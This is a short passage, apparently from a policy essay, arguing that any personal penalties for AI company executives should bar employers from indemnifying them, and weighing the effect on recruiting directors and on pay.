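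Penalties on individual executives matter less for now, because the AI laws mostly penalise companies. If legislators add personal penalties, they should copy the restriction on Grubman and Blodget and extend it to the employer. This could make it harder to hire good directors. The FDIC stresses in its notice that liability insurance helps banks attract them, though it is referring to insurance in general, not cover for penalties. Developers could offer higher salaries to make up for the risk. That would do little harm, because executives would keep the extra pay whether or not they were penalised, so a penalty would still leave them worse off.
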